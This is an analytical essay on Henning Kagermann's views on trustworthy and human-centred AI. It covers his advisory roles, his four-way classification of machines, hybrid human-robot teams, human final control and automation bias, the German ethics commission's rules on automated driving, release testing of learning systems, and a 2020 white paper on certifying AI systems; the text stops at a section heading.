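# Henning Kagermann on trustworthy and human-centred AI

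## Who Kagermann is and which texts state his views

Henning Kagermann, born in Braunschweig in 1947, is a German physicist and a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He was a close adviser to Chancellor Angela Merkel on technology, both while at SAP, which he left in 2009, and afterwards. From 2015, part of his advisory work concerned machine learning. He argued for AI that is human-centred and trustworthy. Human-centred AI means AI designed around human needs, with people setting its goals and keeping the final say. Trustworthy AI is the German and European term for AI that is lawful, safe, explainable and respectful of rights.

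Kagermann came to AI from business software. According to his CV in the German Ethics Council's conference folder *Autonome Systeme* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2017), he took his doctorate in theoretical physics in 1975, joined SAP in 1982 as a manager in software development, and led the company from 1998 to 2009, alone for five of those years. In 2009 he became president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and the public. Two years later he co-founded Industrie 4.0, the German programme for linking factories, products and data through the internet. From 2010 he chaired the steering group of the Innovation Dialogue, in which the federal government consulted business and science, and in 2016 he joined the government's ethics commission on automated and connected driving. Angela Merkel spoke at his farewell from the acatech presidency in May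 2018. According to acatech's *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues and expand the NPE*, she promised to continue the Dialogue and cited AI as a field in which Germany had once been among the leaders but had fallen behind in applying the technology.

Kagermann also had a business interest in the subject. In 2017, while he was recommending collaborative robots to the public, he joined the supervisory board of KUKA, which makes them. KUKA published his CV for its general meeting the following year. He also had board seats at Nokia until 2014, BMW until 2015, Deutsche Bank until 2018, and Munich Re and Deutsche Post until 2019. He joined the boards of the Indian IT company Wipro in 2009 and the banking-software firm Mambu in 2018. The evidence for the KUKA, Wipro and Mambu seats is years old and doesn't show whether he still holds them in 2026. The Ethics Council's folder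 gives a selection of his memberships that includes an advisory board of the metalworkers' union IG Metall but no companies.

### From the expert forum to the Plattform Lernende Systeme

Kagermann's main work on AI policy began in the High-Tech Forum, a panel of 20 people that advised the federal government on innovation from early 2015. The panel set up eight expert forums, and he was spokesman of the one on autonomous systems (Fachforum Autonome Systeme). Managers from Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and the building-technology firm Hager led three of its six working groups. Researchers from the Fraunhofer Society and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) led two more, and someone from the consumer-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest led the group on society and law. The forum studied factories, road and rail traffic, homes, and places dangerous to people. In a lecture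 transcribed in full in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme* (2017), Kagermann later explained that the members had picked the fields that mattered most to the German economy and had avoided military uses.

In its interim report of April 2016, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016), the forum proposed a modest "community platform" where companies with no experience of AI, machine learning or large data sets could work with other users. The members handed that report to the research minister, Johanna Wanka, at the Hannover trade fair. In the final report a year later, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, they went further and asked the government to add autonomous systems to its list of "future projects", the format it had already used for Industrie 4.0, and to pursue eight recommendations there.

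Wanka's ministry did so in May 2017 under a different name, launching a future project called "Learning Systems" with an expert platform as the first step. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *BMBF launches Platform for Learning Systems* describes the project as an outcome of the expert forum. The platform's steering committee first met that same day, and seven working groups were due to start in October. By 2020 the platform had about 200 members, according to its progress report, *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2020).

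Kagermann contributed to this indirectly. According to a flyer of May 2018 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2018), the ministry started the platform at the suggestion of the expert forum, whose spokesman he was, and acatech, whose president he was. He did not lead the platform, and he is not among the ten steering committee members listed in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*. Wanka and Dieter Spath chaired the committee. Its other first members were Reimund Neugebauer of Fraunhofer, Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI and the entrepreneur Ralf Klinkenberg, and five more people joined at a later meeting. Wahlster provided the continuity with the forum, having led its working group on technology.

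Spath's title causes some confusion because he too was president of acatech in 2017. The academy has two presidents at a time, one from science and one from business (acatech, 2026). Spath succeeded the geoscientist Reinhard Hüttl on 8 February 2017 while Kagermann stayed in office, as GFZ's *Change of president at acatech* (2016) had announced. In May 2018 Kagermann handed his own presidency to Karl-Heinz Streibich, the head of Software AG, and became chairman of acatech's board of trustees. An undated profile, acatech's *Henning Kagermann*, still lists him in that post. Streibich later replaced Spath as co-chair of the platform, beside the new minister Anja Karliczek, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Change to joint leadership* reports. People sometimes assume that Kagermann had a leading role in the platform, probably because his successor at acatech did.

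### Whose words are whose

Because it is easy to credit Kagermann with sentences that a committee wrote, a statement counts here as his own view only if he spoke it or signed it alone. The fullest such text is his lecture to the Ethics Council on 21 June 2017, which survives as a transcript, an abstract and slides (Kagermann 2017, in *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*). He also spoke to traffic lawyers in Goslar on 25 January 2018, but acatech's *Autonomous Systems* (2018) mostly paraphrases that speech, so its exact wording is weaker evidence. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Working life of the future* (2018) contains a few remarks he made about work on 19 February 2018. He speaks there as president of acatech, while Wanka and Spath appear as the platform's chairs.

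Reports that he chaired or co-wrote are less certain evidence of his own views. They include the High-Tech Forum's two reports of 2016 and 2017, the Industrie 4.0 recommendations that acatech published in 2013, and the findings of the ethics commission on driving, of which he was an ordinary member. He shares responsibility for these reports, but they are compromises, and outsiders cannot tell which sentences he would have written differently. The forum noted in its final report that the text gave the forum's opinion and not necessarily that of every member.

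Papers of the Plattform Lernende Systeme that do not carry his name are evidence of the views of a body he helped create. They include its mission statement (*Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*), the 2018 flyer, the 2020 progress report and the papers of its working groups. Agreement between such a paper and his lecture is worth noting, but it does not make the paper a statement of his own views.

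The principle that humans should have the final say illustrates these distinctions. In its 2016 interim report, the forum took the joint position that a person must be able to set an autonomous system's main goal and must always keep the last power of decision. Kagermann clearly endorsed the principle himself on the closing slide of his lecture, which put the human "at the centre and as the last instance of control". In the transcript, however, he never says the line aloud or argues for it, so the reasoning behind it has to be found in other sources.

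Kagermann told the Ethics Council that he had never looked more than five years ahead, and that he still laughed at how often he had been wrong. His 2017 statements are best read as judgements about the technology of that year, which seems to be how he meant them.

### Four kinds of system

The lecture opened the Ethics Council's annual conference in Berlin, on how intelligent machines change us. More than 500 people attended, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Wie wird die Zukunft mit intelligenten Maschinen?* (2017). The organisers had asked Kagermann what self-steering systems can do. He discussed their use in factories (where people and robots would work in mixed teams), traffic, homes and dangerous sites, and ended with advice on gradual introduction, standards, research and data protection. He said he did not know all of AI's unsolved problems, since he did not do AI for its own sake.

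Kagermann first sorted machines into four kinds. He gave two household examples, a robot lawnmower and a robot vacuum cleaner. He called the lawnmower dumb because it followed a set course and left him to trim the edges, whereas the vacuum cleaner drew a new map whenever somebody moved the furniture. He did not use either machine to illustrate all four kinds, but the vacuum cleaner works well for that.

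1. An automated system carries out a fixed sequence of actions by itself. A vacuum cleaner of this kind drives the same lanes every day. Its owner knows exactly what it will do, and it will do exactly that when there is a new armchair in the way.
2. A learning system builds up its knowledge through training, and the manufacturer tests it before putting it into service. The manufacturer might train the vacuum cleaner on many thousands of pictures of rooms until it can tell a cable from a shadow, and then copy the result into every machine. What the machine knows does not change in the customer's home.
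3. A self-learning system goes on adding to its knowledge while in use. This vacuum cleaner finds out that crumbs collect under the table and that one particular rug catches in its brushes. After a year, two machines from the same production line behave differently, and nobody has tested either of them in its present state.
4. A self-steering system reaches a given goal by itself and adapts to the situation. The owner asks for a clean floor, and the machine works out a route around a guest's suitcase. The owner can no longer say in advance which way it will go. Kagermann called this loss of predictability the price one pays.

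He presented the four as steps on a path from automation to autonomy, but they don't really form a single sequence. Learning and self-learning concern where a machine's knowledge comes from and when that knowledge stops changing, while self-steering concerns how the machine acts. A vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route using rules a programmer wrote by hand is self-steering, even though it hasn't learned anything in his sense. The distinction is still useful for newer technology. A language model that a company trains, tests and then supplies unchanged to all its users is a learning system in Kagermann's terms. If a developer uses that model to build a software agent that plans its own steps towards a goal, the agent is self-steering as well.

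Self-steering was only one part of what Kagermann called an autonomous system, which also needs sensors to take in its surroundings and motors or other actuators to act on them. Among other features, he listed the ability to explain itself and a tolerance for faults. For example, if a machine needs a second to work out what to do but has only half a second, the half-finished result should still be usable. He also listed the ability to self-learn, which is in some tension with his advice on the next slide against self-learning in safety-critical functions for the time being.

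### What machine learning gains and loses

Kagermann explained the rise of learning systems as the third answer to an old question, how to get knowledge into a computer. In a classical program, a programmer writes down every step between input and output. In the 1980s, developers tried to bypass the programmer by having experts enter their facts and rules in a knowledge base, and algorithms drew conclusions from it. With machine learning, the computer derives what it needs from examples. His first slide compares the three approaches.

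| Approach | Source of the knowledge | Bottleneck | Effort | Ability to explain results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | A programmer writes each step | The programmer | High to build, laborious to adapt | Low |
| Knowledge base | Experts enter facts and rules | The knowledge base | High to build and to maintain | Good |
| Machine learning | The computer extracts patterns from data | The training data | Low to build, easy to adapt | Poor |

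He gave hand-written programs a low mark although their rules can be read. In practice, he said, nobody can be sure that the code does what the documentation describes, even when programmers document their work. The poor mark for machine learning has a more fundamental cause, which he illustrated with deep learning. Deep learning uses artificial neural networks with many layers (up to about 100 at the time). In his example, a camera supplies a grid of pixels, successive layers identify parts of objects, then objects, then the whole scene, and the network outputs "accident on the country road". The pattern of connections between the artificial neurons takes the place of a program, and training changes that pattern. Nobody has written a rule for accidents that could be given as the reason for the output.

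Kagermann himself qualified "low effort" a few minutes later, when he included among the unsolved problems the considerable work of feeding such systems with data and the difficulty of learning from few examples, which people do so well. Machine learning had moved much of the labour from writing code to collecting and labelling data.

### One term, two meanings

Plattform Lernende Systeme adopted the word "learning" but gave it a wider sense. Its mission statement defines learning systems as machines, robots and software that learn from data and independently carry out abstractly described tasks without anyone programming each step. This is very close to acatech's account of the Goslar speech, which defines an autonomous system as a machine or program that achieves a defined goal on its own, without needing every step programmed in advance. The autonomous systems the forum had studied therefore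 overlap heavily with the learning systems the platform discusses.

The platform's wider definition of "learning systems" also includes those that keep learning after release. In his lecture, Kagermann uses the term for systems that have finished learning when the manufacturer tests them, and puts those that keep learning afterwards in a separate class. A recommendation on "learning systems" in one of the platform's papers may therefore apply to machines that change in use, which he did not yet want to rely on for a car's safety.

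## People and machines working together

Kagermann made three claims about human-centred AI: people set the frame and the goals, people keep the final control, and machines complement human abilities but do not replace them. These are different kinds of statement, and evidence against one may not affect the others.

In a column for the German physicists' magazine *Physik Journal*, Kagermann (2018) explained that AI recognises patterns, adapts to its surroundings and reacts independently, but makes decisions only "in this specific sense", while people set the frame and the goals. He therefore called for society to negotiate the social, ethical and legal questions, starting from what people use the systems for, so that AI proves to be a helpful and safe service provider at home and at work. His claim that people set the goals describes AI as it was when he wrote.

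Kagermann's claim about final control was a demand from the outset. On the last slide of his 2017 lecture, he put it directly below a call to explain opportunities and risks and to channel technological development. That development would not need channelling if it were going to leave people in control anyway.

"Complement, not replace" is harder to classify. On the same slide it is an undated statement about what autonomous systems can do, so it can be read as a forecast as well as a description. But nearly the same sentence appears in acatech's *Innovationspotenziale der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (2016), a study of how people and machines interact, as part of a "target picture" of how things ought to turn out. Kagermann had overall charge of that study, but the academy's staff wrote the text after interviews with 87 experts, including him. The only part he signed alone is the foreword,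 where he wrote that the benefit of machines to people and society must be at the centre. The sentence about replacement probably began as a wish, and it is safest to read it partly as a wish in the lecture too.

### The hybrid team

In a 2016 essay for Hitachi Hyoron, the Japanese company's technical journal, Kagermann argued that the division of work was changing because digitalisation helps people overcome their cognitive limits, whereas steam, electricity and industrial automation had mostly addressed their physical ones. The old arrangement, in which machines supplied the force and workers did the thinking, no longer fits a machine that also looks things up, plans and makes proposals.

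Kagermann's model for the factory was the hybrid team, in which people with augmented-reality displays work alongside autonomous robots and "softbots" (software agents without a body). Each member takes the tasks that suit its abilities, they solve problems together, and the team reorganises itself when something unforeseen happens. Kagermann took his illustration from a DFKI project called HySociaTea. The concept may well be Wolfgang Wahlster's, since an English version of the slide in acatech's *Industry 4.0* (2019) credits him.

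The slide ends with a rule that robots must adapt to the behaviour of people. One reason is safety. Older industrial robots repeated fixed movements behind a fence that kept workers out. By October 2016 robots were leaving their cages to work "shoulder to shoulder" with people, as Kagermann put it in a speech quoted in acatech's *Mensch und Maschine* (2016). Without the fence, a robot that does not respond to an arm in its path is dangerous. Another reason is that people differ. In its study, acatech wanted machines to suit each user's abilities and needs, so that somebody with little training or a bad back could work with them.

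The academy also wanted users to know at all times what state a machine is in and what it will do next. But a robot that adjusts to the person beside it is harder to predict than one that repeats itself, and Kagermann had said that machines become less predictable when they steer themselves. One way to reduce the problem is for the robot to check with the person before it acts.

### One refrigerator, two robots

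The study has a worked example of such a team. Marta, an invented worker, does final assembly in a household appliance plant. Customers configure their own models online, so her work varies. Her first job of the day is a refrigerator, which she builds with two robots.

The company's IT system gives Marta the parts list and opens the drawers that hold the right tools. Her 3D glasses show the instructions for this customer's model. The robots do the heavy work, and when they need a new movement she takes one "by the hand", guides it through the motion and then refines the result in an app. If a part is missing from the store, she sends a robot for it. The robot asks whether she needs the blue screw or the silver-grey one, and adds that according to the drawing it should be the blue one. When a part jams, Marta works out what to do. The academy offered this scenario to help people think about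 design choices, and expressly said it was not a forecast.

In *Revitalizing Human-Machine Interaction for the Advancement of Society*, Kagermann and Nonaka (2019) started from countries such as Germany and Japan, where the workforce, machines and infrastructure are all ageing. They expected productivity to decline as people's strength and reactions weaken. Robotics and AI may help, but they also take over routine cognitive tasks that people used to do. Older workers can therefore find their routine knowledge losing value as their bodies slow down.

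They proposed a "human-centred manufacturing system" in which people concentrate on improving their skills throughout their lives and keep creating work of high added value. In Marta's case, the robots would lift, the glasses would reduce how much she has to remember, and she would use the time saved to learn new models and teach the robots to build them. Her position would then depend on a steady supply of new things to teach, since a robot needs to learn each movement only once.

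acatech had similar hopes for people with health problems or few qualifications. Individual assistance systems would let them do productive work and train them on the job, which would also ease the shortage of skilled labour a little. One publicly funded project, MaxiMMI, was developing controls suited to older workers.

Kagermann edited the 2019 paper with Youichi Nonaka, a senior researcher at Hitachi, according to *Automation*, a list of the company's publications. In a later article about Nonaka's work, Hitachi described the paper's vision as one in which people and machines share knowledge as equals. That fits poorly with the lecture, in which one of the partners makes the final decision.

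The quality of Marta's job depends less on the equipment than the story suggests. In *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, the industrial sociologist Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026) distinguishes two ways of designing such a workplace. Digital systems can give workers strict instructions, which narrows their scope to act and lowers the skills they need, or they can assist with varied work from which people keep learning. The glasses and the self-opening drawers would suit either design. Marta has the better kind of job because she changes tasks, teaches the robots and deals with faults, and a manager could take all of that away without replacing any machines.

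Not everybody wants Marta's job, either. Hirsch-Kreinsen reports that low-skilled employees, for example in logistics, often prefer restrictive and predictable routines because they find them less stressful, and that employees have rejected experiments with group work on various occasions. Some of them might well see lifelong skill improvement as one more demand from their employer.

### Was Industrie 4.0 led by technology?

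The doubt about Marta's workplace applies to the whole programme that Kagermann co-founded. In *Industrie 4.0 und soziale Innovation*, the social researcher Kopp (2016) called Industrie 4.0 a technology-centred vision. He criticised its inflated expectations, neglect of risks, limited provision for participation and narrow focus on production. He wanted the people affected to help decide what the technology should do as well as how companies introduce it, though he did not reject the programme. He also noted that Industrie 4.0 had prompted a parallel debate about work, "Arbeiten 4.0", which became established only in early 2015.

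The main reply to this critique, which Hirsch-Kreinsen largely accepts, is that the unions took part from the start. He writes that computer scientists, engineers and company representatives conceived the programme, but its development brought together government, business, science, trade associations and "above all" the metalworkers' union. The consequences for work were therefore a topic from the outset. Kagermann sat on one of the union's advisory boards. The 2016 study fits this account. Reiner Hoffmann of the German Trade Union Confederation was among its reviewers, and in Marta's plant both management and the works council followed the ideal of human-centred automation when the robots arrived.

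Union involvement shows that people discussed work, but not that workers' needs decided which technology to build. Hirsch-Kreinsen largely concedes this point to the critics. In Industrie 4.0, he writes, digital technology is the starting point and work is a "loosely coupled dependent variable". The European Commission's Industry 5.0, announced in 2021, reverses the order, at least on paper, by starting from norms for human-centred work and fitting the technology to them. The current trends that he cites from Kagermann and Wahlster's retrospective *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0* (2022) include industrial AI, 5G in factories, team robotics, self-steering transport inside the plant and trustworthy data infrastructures. All of these are technologies, although team robotics is close to the hybrid team. Kopp seems to be right that the programme began with technology, and Hirsch-Kreinsen that unions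 then had a say in it.

That say is now weaker. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen, unions facing relocations and job losses have turned away from questions of work design. "The hut is burning", as one union representative put it. Investment in Industrie 4.0 has stagnated and in part declined in small and medium-sized firms, although some large companies have added advanced applications. Human-centred design makes investment harder because its costs come early and its economic benefits only in the long term. Ten years earlier, Kagermann had warned in Hitachi Hyoron that smaller firms were hesitating and falling behind.

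### Does the final say amount to control?

The experts acatech interviewed wanted the human to be the "conductor of technology". The academy proposed that people should be able to switch a machine off at any time if this is safe, and otherwise to bring it quickly into a safe resting state.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI, makes a similar idea a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

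In another invented case from the 2016 study, Felix has shattered his foot while climbing. An AI system combines his records with the relevant biomedical data and proposes a plan for the operation, and robots lay out the instruments. The doctors have the final say, but they don't have time to read everything the system has drawn on. If they reject its plan, they have to produce a better one themselves, which takes far more effort than approving it.

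Experimental evidence suggests that expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system and that they were free to overrule. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

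An off-switch does little to prevent this kind of error, because people press it only if they notice that something is wrong. Awareness of the bias may help somewhat, but European legislators did not always rely on it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Kagermann's demand for human control makes sense, but it is met only if the person at the end of the process has the time and independent information to disagree.

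### Jobs, social division and superhuman intelligence

Kagermann's closing slide also listed three public worries, all phrased as questions. On loss of control, he asked whether and when there would be a "superhuman" intelligence able to improve itself. On social division, he asked who would have access to autonomous systems. On jobs, he asked whether society could develop new occupations fast enough, and which activities people do better. His general response was to communicate the opportunities and risks and to channel the technology. He did not answer the question about superhuman intelligence on the slide, so it gives no basis for saying that he predicts such a system or rules it out. If one did arrive and chose its own goals, his description of people as the ones who set the goals would no longer hold.

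He was more confident about jobs. On an earlier slide about factories he had listed job losses as a risk, though under the heading "acceptance", as if the main difficulty were how people would react. A year later, Kagermann argued that computers and robots had made work enormously more efficient and deeply changed employment, and that Germany had robust growth and nearly full employment precisely because it had invested in modern industry. This is a reasonable point against the idea that automation must cause mass unemployment, but it rests on one country's experience with an earlier technology, and the short column does not separate the effect of automation from other causes of the boom. In the 2016 study, too, more skilled jobs appear than automation destroys, but this is again part of the target picture and not a forecast.

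More recent labour-market analyses make the question of social division look more pressing. Hitachi's article on Nonaka's work cites the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2025* and projections by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Machines are increasingly replacing routine work that needs mid-level skills. Demand is growing for creative and specialised work, but also for jobs that are hard to automate, such as cleaning and sorting waste. So a worker who loses a mid-level job may not move up into the high-value work that Kagermann and Nonaka had in mind. Nonaka responds that AI should extend human abilities instead of replacing them, a goal he says requires retraining and fair recognition for essential work.

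Views on which activities people do better than machines have kept changing. In 2016 the experts in the acatech study still saw a clear division, in which robots were better at tasks requiring strength and precise repetition, and people at those requiring improvisation, creativity and perception. They expected this division to loosen within five to ten years, by 2026 at the latest, as robots became more flexible and took over some decisions. Kagermann's own list of AI applications in 2017 already included reports, pictures and musical compositions, which are hardly routine work.

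Whether "complement, not replace" is true depends on whether it refers to tasks or people. It is already false for some tasks, since machines are taking over the routine mid-level work that Hitachi describes. For people, it depends largely on how many a company still needs. If better robots let Marta assemble as many refrigerators as five workers used to, and the plant sells no more than before, the robots complement Marta, but the other four workers will need other work.

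## What makes a learning system worthy of trust

In 2017 Kagermann said that trust in a learning system depends on the manufacturer finishing its training and the system passing a test before people rely on it. His example was the self-driving car, which he had discussed with car makers and the federal ethics commission on automated driving.

### One network for every car

Kagermann described four steps for bringing a manufacturer's new model onto the market in his lecture, transcribed in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017), and on the accompanying slides.

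1. The manufacturer trains a neural network to steer this model, using data from its own fleet.
2. Before release, the network has to pass tests from a central catalogue of traffic scenarios.
3. If it passes, the release covers the whole vehicle type. The manufacturer clones the network and puts an identical copy into every car.
4. The manufacturer goes on collecting accident data. Every two years or so it retrains the network and the tests start again, much as German cars go back to the TÜV, the technical inspection service, for their regular check.

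One test can cover a million cars because the network on the road is the same one that passed. A self-learning car keeps changing in use, so its network no longer matches the one tested. Kagermann saw the appeal of a car that learns where to be careful, as somebody who drives the same route every day does. But he objected that each car would end up with a different "brain", and that nobody could know whether new learning would override behaviour the test had confirmed, perhaps even ethical rules that programmers had built in. A car that passes a school at half past five every morning and never meets a child might learn that it can go faster there, and its release test would not reveal this.

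On the slide, Kagermann called self-learning "not yet" advisable for safety-critical functions. Aloud, he said more broadly that the state of research did not make self-learning systems advisable, and added that he hoped research would continue. The slide probably reflects his view better, since he had no obvious reason to object to self-learning in low-risk products such as vacuum cleaners.

The procedure depends heavily on the data used for training and testing. Real accidents are hard to find in sufficient numbers, so Kagermann pointed to simulation, where a computer can produce almost millions of situations by varying the size of a pedestrian, the speed of the car or the position of the sun. This helps with rare events, but someone still has to think of what to vary. Beining (2020), in *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?*, a paper for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung,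 gives the example of a system that recognises the edge of the road with great certainty in sunshine but fails completely in rain. A car with this system would still pass if the test catalogue included too little rain.

### What the ethics commission decided

The transport ministry's ethics commission had presented its report the day before the lecture. The former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired the commission, whose 14 members included managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the head of the federation of consumer organisations. According to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), Kagermann helped to formulate the 20 rules. He also led one of the five working groups, on responsibility for software and infrastructure, so he was more closely involved with some of the rules than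 an ordinary member, but they are the commission's joint position.

The commission was a little more permissive about self-learning than Kagermann. BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the English version of the report, accepts systems that learn while driving if, and to the extent that, they make traffic safer. They must also meet the safety requirements for vehicle-control functions and must not undermine the commission's other rules. These conditions correspond closely to Kagermann's two objections, and he judged that research had not yet met them. The commission also wanted a neutral body to keep the central catalogue of scenarios and develop general standards from it, possibly including acceptance tests.

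Under the rules on human life, the state may license automated driving only if it can be expected to cause less harm than human driving, a "positive balance of risks", even if some accidents remain. Kagermann told the Ethics Council that human error lay behind 90% of fatal accidents, in a country with about 3,500 road deaths a year. He promised that automated driving would prevent a significant number of fatal accidents, but not the full 90%.

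If a car cannot avoid an accident, it must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that this rule could have bad results, since damage to property can include an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases. A car must never choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, offset one person's life against another's, or sacrifice somebody who had no part in creating the risk.

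But the commission also said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reconciled the two positions by comparing such programming to vaccination. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so a program that lowers the risk equally for everyone is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later fails to save. The commission still considered it wrong to deliberately kill one uninvolved person to rescue several others. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them, and they recommended further study. Two months after the report, the government sent parliament a plan of measures in response (Bundesregierung, 2017).

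### Who was driving?

Kagermann expected a long period in which people and cars would share the driving. At one stage, the driver can take their hands off the wheel for a while but has to keep watching. At a later stage, the car handles a whole task, such as two hours on the motorway, while the driver does other work. Responsibility then shifts between driver and car during a single journey, and after a crash someone has to establish which of them had it.

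His solution was a "black box" recorder that would show when the machine was driving, when the human was, and whether the human had enough time to take over. Liability would then fall on the system or on the vehicle's keeper. The drawback is that the recorder creates a detailed record of people's movements, and he asked how long it should be stored but gave no answer.

The commission made similar demands. It must always be clear who is in control, and the car must document each handover. Sudden handovers should hardly ever be necessary, because a driver who has been answering e-mails cannot judge a dangerous situation in a second. If there is no time for a handover, the car must reach a safe condition by itself. The final human control that Kagermann wanted therefore cannot mean that a person steps in during every emergency.

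Over the longer term, responsibility also shifts from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on roads and rules. The commission applied ordinary product liability and compared automated systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates when it shouldn't and kills someone, a wrong has been done, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise the risk. Manufacturers must, however, keep monitoring the systems they have sold and improve them where this is possible and reasonable. So the commission expected cars to change after release, even if they do not learn on their own.

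### The problems Kagermann called unsolved

Kagermann's list of unsolved problems in 2017 had six entries, and progress on them since then has been very uneven.

The first requirement was that the end user should get an understandable reason for a result. In 2026 a language model can give a fluent reason for almost anything it produces, but that reason is also generated text and may not match the computation that led to the answer. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a network, but this helps them more than it helps a customer whose loan application was rejected, and the problem is still open.

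Robustness meant that small changes in the data should not disrupt the result. Training on much larger and more varied data has made systems far less brittle. Slight changes to a question or an image can still produce a different answer, though, and attackers can search for such changes. Overfitting, in which a network trains for so long that it fits its examples too closely, is easier to manage. Developers hold back some data and check whether performance on it gets worse during training.

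The problems of labour and data have changed most. Models now do much of their learning by predicting missing parts of unlabelled text and images, so people label far less by hand. A trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples. This only partly matches the human ability that Kagermann admired, because the model has first been trained on far more material than any person could take in.

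Guaranteeing a confidence level remains the hardest problem for a car. Kagermann said that if automated driving must bring a "significant" gain in safety, the public will want to know what "significant" means, and whether it is 99.999%. Nobody could say exactly. Statistical methods can now give guarantees of this type, but they generally assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, which is not always true on the road.

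Judging a fleet's safety by counting accidents alone takes a very long time. German vehicles cover about 750 billion kilometres a year, so 3,500 deaths is a rate, *r*, of about one per 215 million kilometres. If a new fleet were exactly as dangerous as the average, the probability of its driving *n* kilometres without a death would be about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is 3/*r*. So the manufacturer would need around 640 million kilometres without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than average. Showing that they are safer would take longer. After retraining, that record strictly applies only to the old network, so a catalogue of scenarios that testers can rerun overnight is very useful despite its gaps.

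### Beginning where people are in danger

Kagermann recommended that society introduce autonomous systems one use at a time rather than wait until all this was solved. For each use, people should weigh the benefit to individuals and society against the risk, and allow it if the balance is good. If the third or fourth use turns out badly, they can reject that one without giving up the technology as a whole.

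Kagermann wanted to begin using learning systems in places that are dangerous to people, where he expected high public acceptance. He asked why a human being must still defuse a bomb. Robots could also clear mines, remove contaminated soil and dismantle nuclear power stations. But he saw problems with this too. Armies could use the same machines, and robots lacked the everyday intelligence to work alone for hours, so they often needed remote control. He called remote control a crutch because the connection can fail.

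This is sensible advice about where to start, but success in a ruined reactor is weak evidence that a system will work on a city street, because the reactor has trained operators and hardly any bystanders. Kagermann thought a city with only robot cars would be relatively easy and that the real difficulty was mixed traffic, which any gradual introduction produces.

Some services can also be provided in a good or a bad way. In one of Kagermann's cases, a networked home looks after somebody who has just left hospital. If the person falls, it can alert a neighbour, who may arrive ten minutes before the ambulance. A care robot can lay out the patient's pills, but it must not force a patient who refuses to take them. Kagermann was sure of this for people who know what they are doing but left the question open for those who only half know. The ethics commission used the same example and was stricter,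 rejecting machine orders that a person has to obey.

### When a system needs a certificate

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a white paper that the Plattform Lernende Systeme published in November 2020, proposes which systems need a test and who should carry it out. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel wrote it with 17 co-authors. Kagermann was not among them, although the periodic retest he described for cars resembles their proposal.

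Certification means that an independent body confirms, usually for a limited time, that a product or process meets set standards. Heesen and colleagues would require it according to a system's "criticality", which combines the harm the system could do to life or to other protected interests, such as privacy and the environment, with how far people can avoid it, switch functions off or choose a different product. Criticality depends on how the technology is used as well as on the technology itself. A robot vacuum cleaner acts very independently and is mostly harmless, but the assessment changes if it sends data about the household to its manufacturer.

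The white paper's examples run from hardly any control to a possible ban:

| Use | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Spam filter | No certificate; the manufacturer can make voluntary commitments |
| Algorithm that allocates university places | Certification by an independent body |
| Credit rating by a company with great market power | Certification by a public authority |
| Self-driving car | Official approval |
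| Remote biometric identification | Possible restrictions or a ban |

The two parts of criticality do not simply offset each other. A system that endangers lives is not harmless just because its user can intervene. The authors did not set exact thresholds between the levels, but left them to public debate and further research.

Every certified system would have to meet six minimum criteria:

- transparency, including results that people can trace and check, and clear responsibility
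- safety and reliability
- avoidance of unintended harm to people, other systems and the environment
- equal treatment without discrimination
- protection of privacy
- self-determination, which includes knowing that an AI system is involved and what role people have in the decision

A further set of criteria, called "certification plus", is voluntary. It covers open interfaces, sustainability, clear limits on what the system does, and human-centred design, including a sensible division of work between people and machines. These criteria are voluntary because they go beyond the purpose of the minimum criteria, which is to prevent evident and immediate dangers. This is a striking choice for a body that wants AI to serve people, since a system that leaves its user with dull, narrow work could still earn the basic certificate.

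The authors also wanted to avoid overregulation, fearing that costly procedures would keep start-ups out of the market or push competitors towards technologies that need no certificate. They therefore wanted to build on existing standards, add only what AI specifically requires, and let manufacturers certify a replaced component without repeating the whole process. Müller-Quade, a cryptographer, observed in acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020) that developers sometimes leave IT systems unimproved because recertification costs too much. A rule meant to increase safety can therefore keep an inferior version in use.

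### Can a test settle a question of values?

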